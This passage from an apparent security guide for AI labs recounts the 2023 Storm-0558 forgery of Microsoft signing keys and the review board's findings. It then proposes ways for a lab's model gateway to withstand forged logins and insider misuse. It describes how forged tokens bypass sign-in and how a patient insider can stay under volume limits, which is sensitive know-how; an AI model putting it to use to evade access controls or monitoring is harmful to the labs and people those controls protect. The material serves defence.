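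### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Almost every control in the first table depends on the identity provider correctly reporting who has signed in. In 2023, attackers forged Microsoft authentication tokens and read other people's email without logging in as them.

An identity provider signs its tokens with a private key, and applications trust any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge a token for any user. The user's password, hardware key and recovery rules don't prevent this, because the attacker skips sign-in.

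The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a group linked to China, used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into mailboxes at 22 organizations and the personal accounts of more than 500 people. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

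Two mistakes made the stolen key much more powerful. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer signing keys after doing so manually contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and some of its software didn't check which kind had signed a token, so the consumer key also opened business mailboxes.

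The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft invalidated the key eight days later. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, so few other victims could have detected the intrusion this way.

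Investigators had trouble telling forged tokens from stolen ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because it suspected the attackers had copied tokens from them. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft of the key and, nine months later, still didn't know how it had happened. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation involving a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024.

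Microsoft suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion but has no direct evidence. In that intrusion, Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device before Microsoft acquired the engineer's company. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the attackers captured a token from the device and replayed it to enter the corporate network. A lab that buys a startup should therefore give the startup's staff new laptops before connecting them to anything sensitive.

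### Limiting damage from a forged login

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable. It recommended replacing signing keys automatically and often, storing them in isolated systems, and limiting each key to one customer where possible. It also recommended recording every token issued, so that a service can reject any token missing from the record. At least one major cloud company already used each of the practices it listed.

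Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft suggests using a signing key for no more than 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among customers, three months if each customer has its own, and a year if an organization runs the system itself. A lab should ask its identity provider how old the oldest active key is.

Microsoft has since made several of these changes. It now generates, stores and automatically replaces its signing keys in dedicated security hardware, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025, one hardened software library was checking 90% of the tokens that its business identity service issued for Microsoft's own applications. The other 10% matters because a weak check in one application was enough for the 2023 breach.

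A lab that relies on an outside identity provider, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's in 2024, can't make all of these changes itself. In particular, the Board notes that outside services can't check tokens against a cloud provider's record of the ones it issued. But the lab can reduce how much its gateway depends on the provider's signature:

- The browser can pass along a temporary reference instead of a token, and the chat page can use it to fetch the token directly from the identity provider. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that this gives the system a chance to detect tokens that the provider never issued.
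- The gateway can require a device certificate that the lab issues through a separate system. The attacker would then need a lab laptop as well as a forged token.
- For its most restricted models, the gateway can keep its own list of researchers' hardware keys and verify each touch itself. This adds another set of keys to manage, so it makes sense only for a small group.

The lab can also test for the flaw that let the consumer key open business accounts by signing a token with a key from its test environment and sending it to the real gateway. The gateway should reject the token and alert the security team. If the request gets any answer from a model, that is a serious failure.

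Keeping logs longer also helps. Microsoft's standard 30-day log retention left some doubt about when the intrusion began. The Board recommends keeping logs of access to a signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

### Misuse by an entitled employee

An employee who misuses her own access passes every check in the first table. Volume limits help only a little if she is patient. A researcher who is allowed to send Heron 300 prompts a day could collect 75,000 answers in 250 working days without exceeding her limit.

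The State Department's alert detected the use of forged tokens because it flagged unusual behaviour even when the credential was accepted as valid. This suggests a better approach for labs, which could monitor for unusual use of their models, as Google's Beyond Zero is designed to do. Such monitoring would probably miss an employee whose misuse looks like her normal work.

The lab can at least test whether its analysts notice unusual prompts in the logs. With the security chief's approval, and without telling the analysts, a few researchers could send harmless prompts that clearly don't fit their projects. The lab would then record how long it takes for someone to ask about them. If nobody asks within a month, the logs are doing little to prevent a theft, though they may still help investigators after one.
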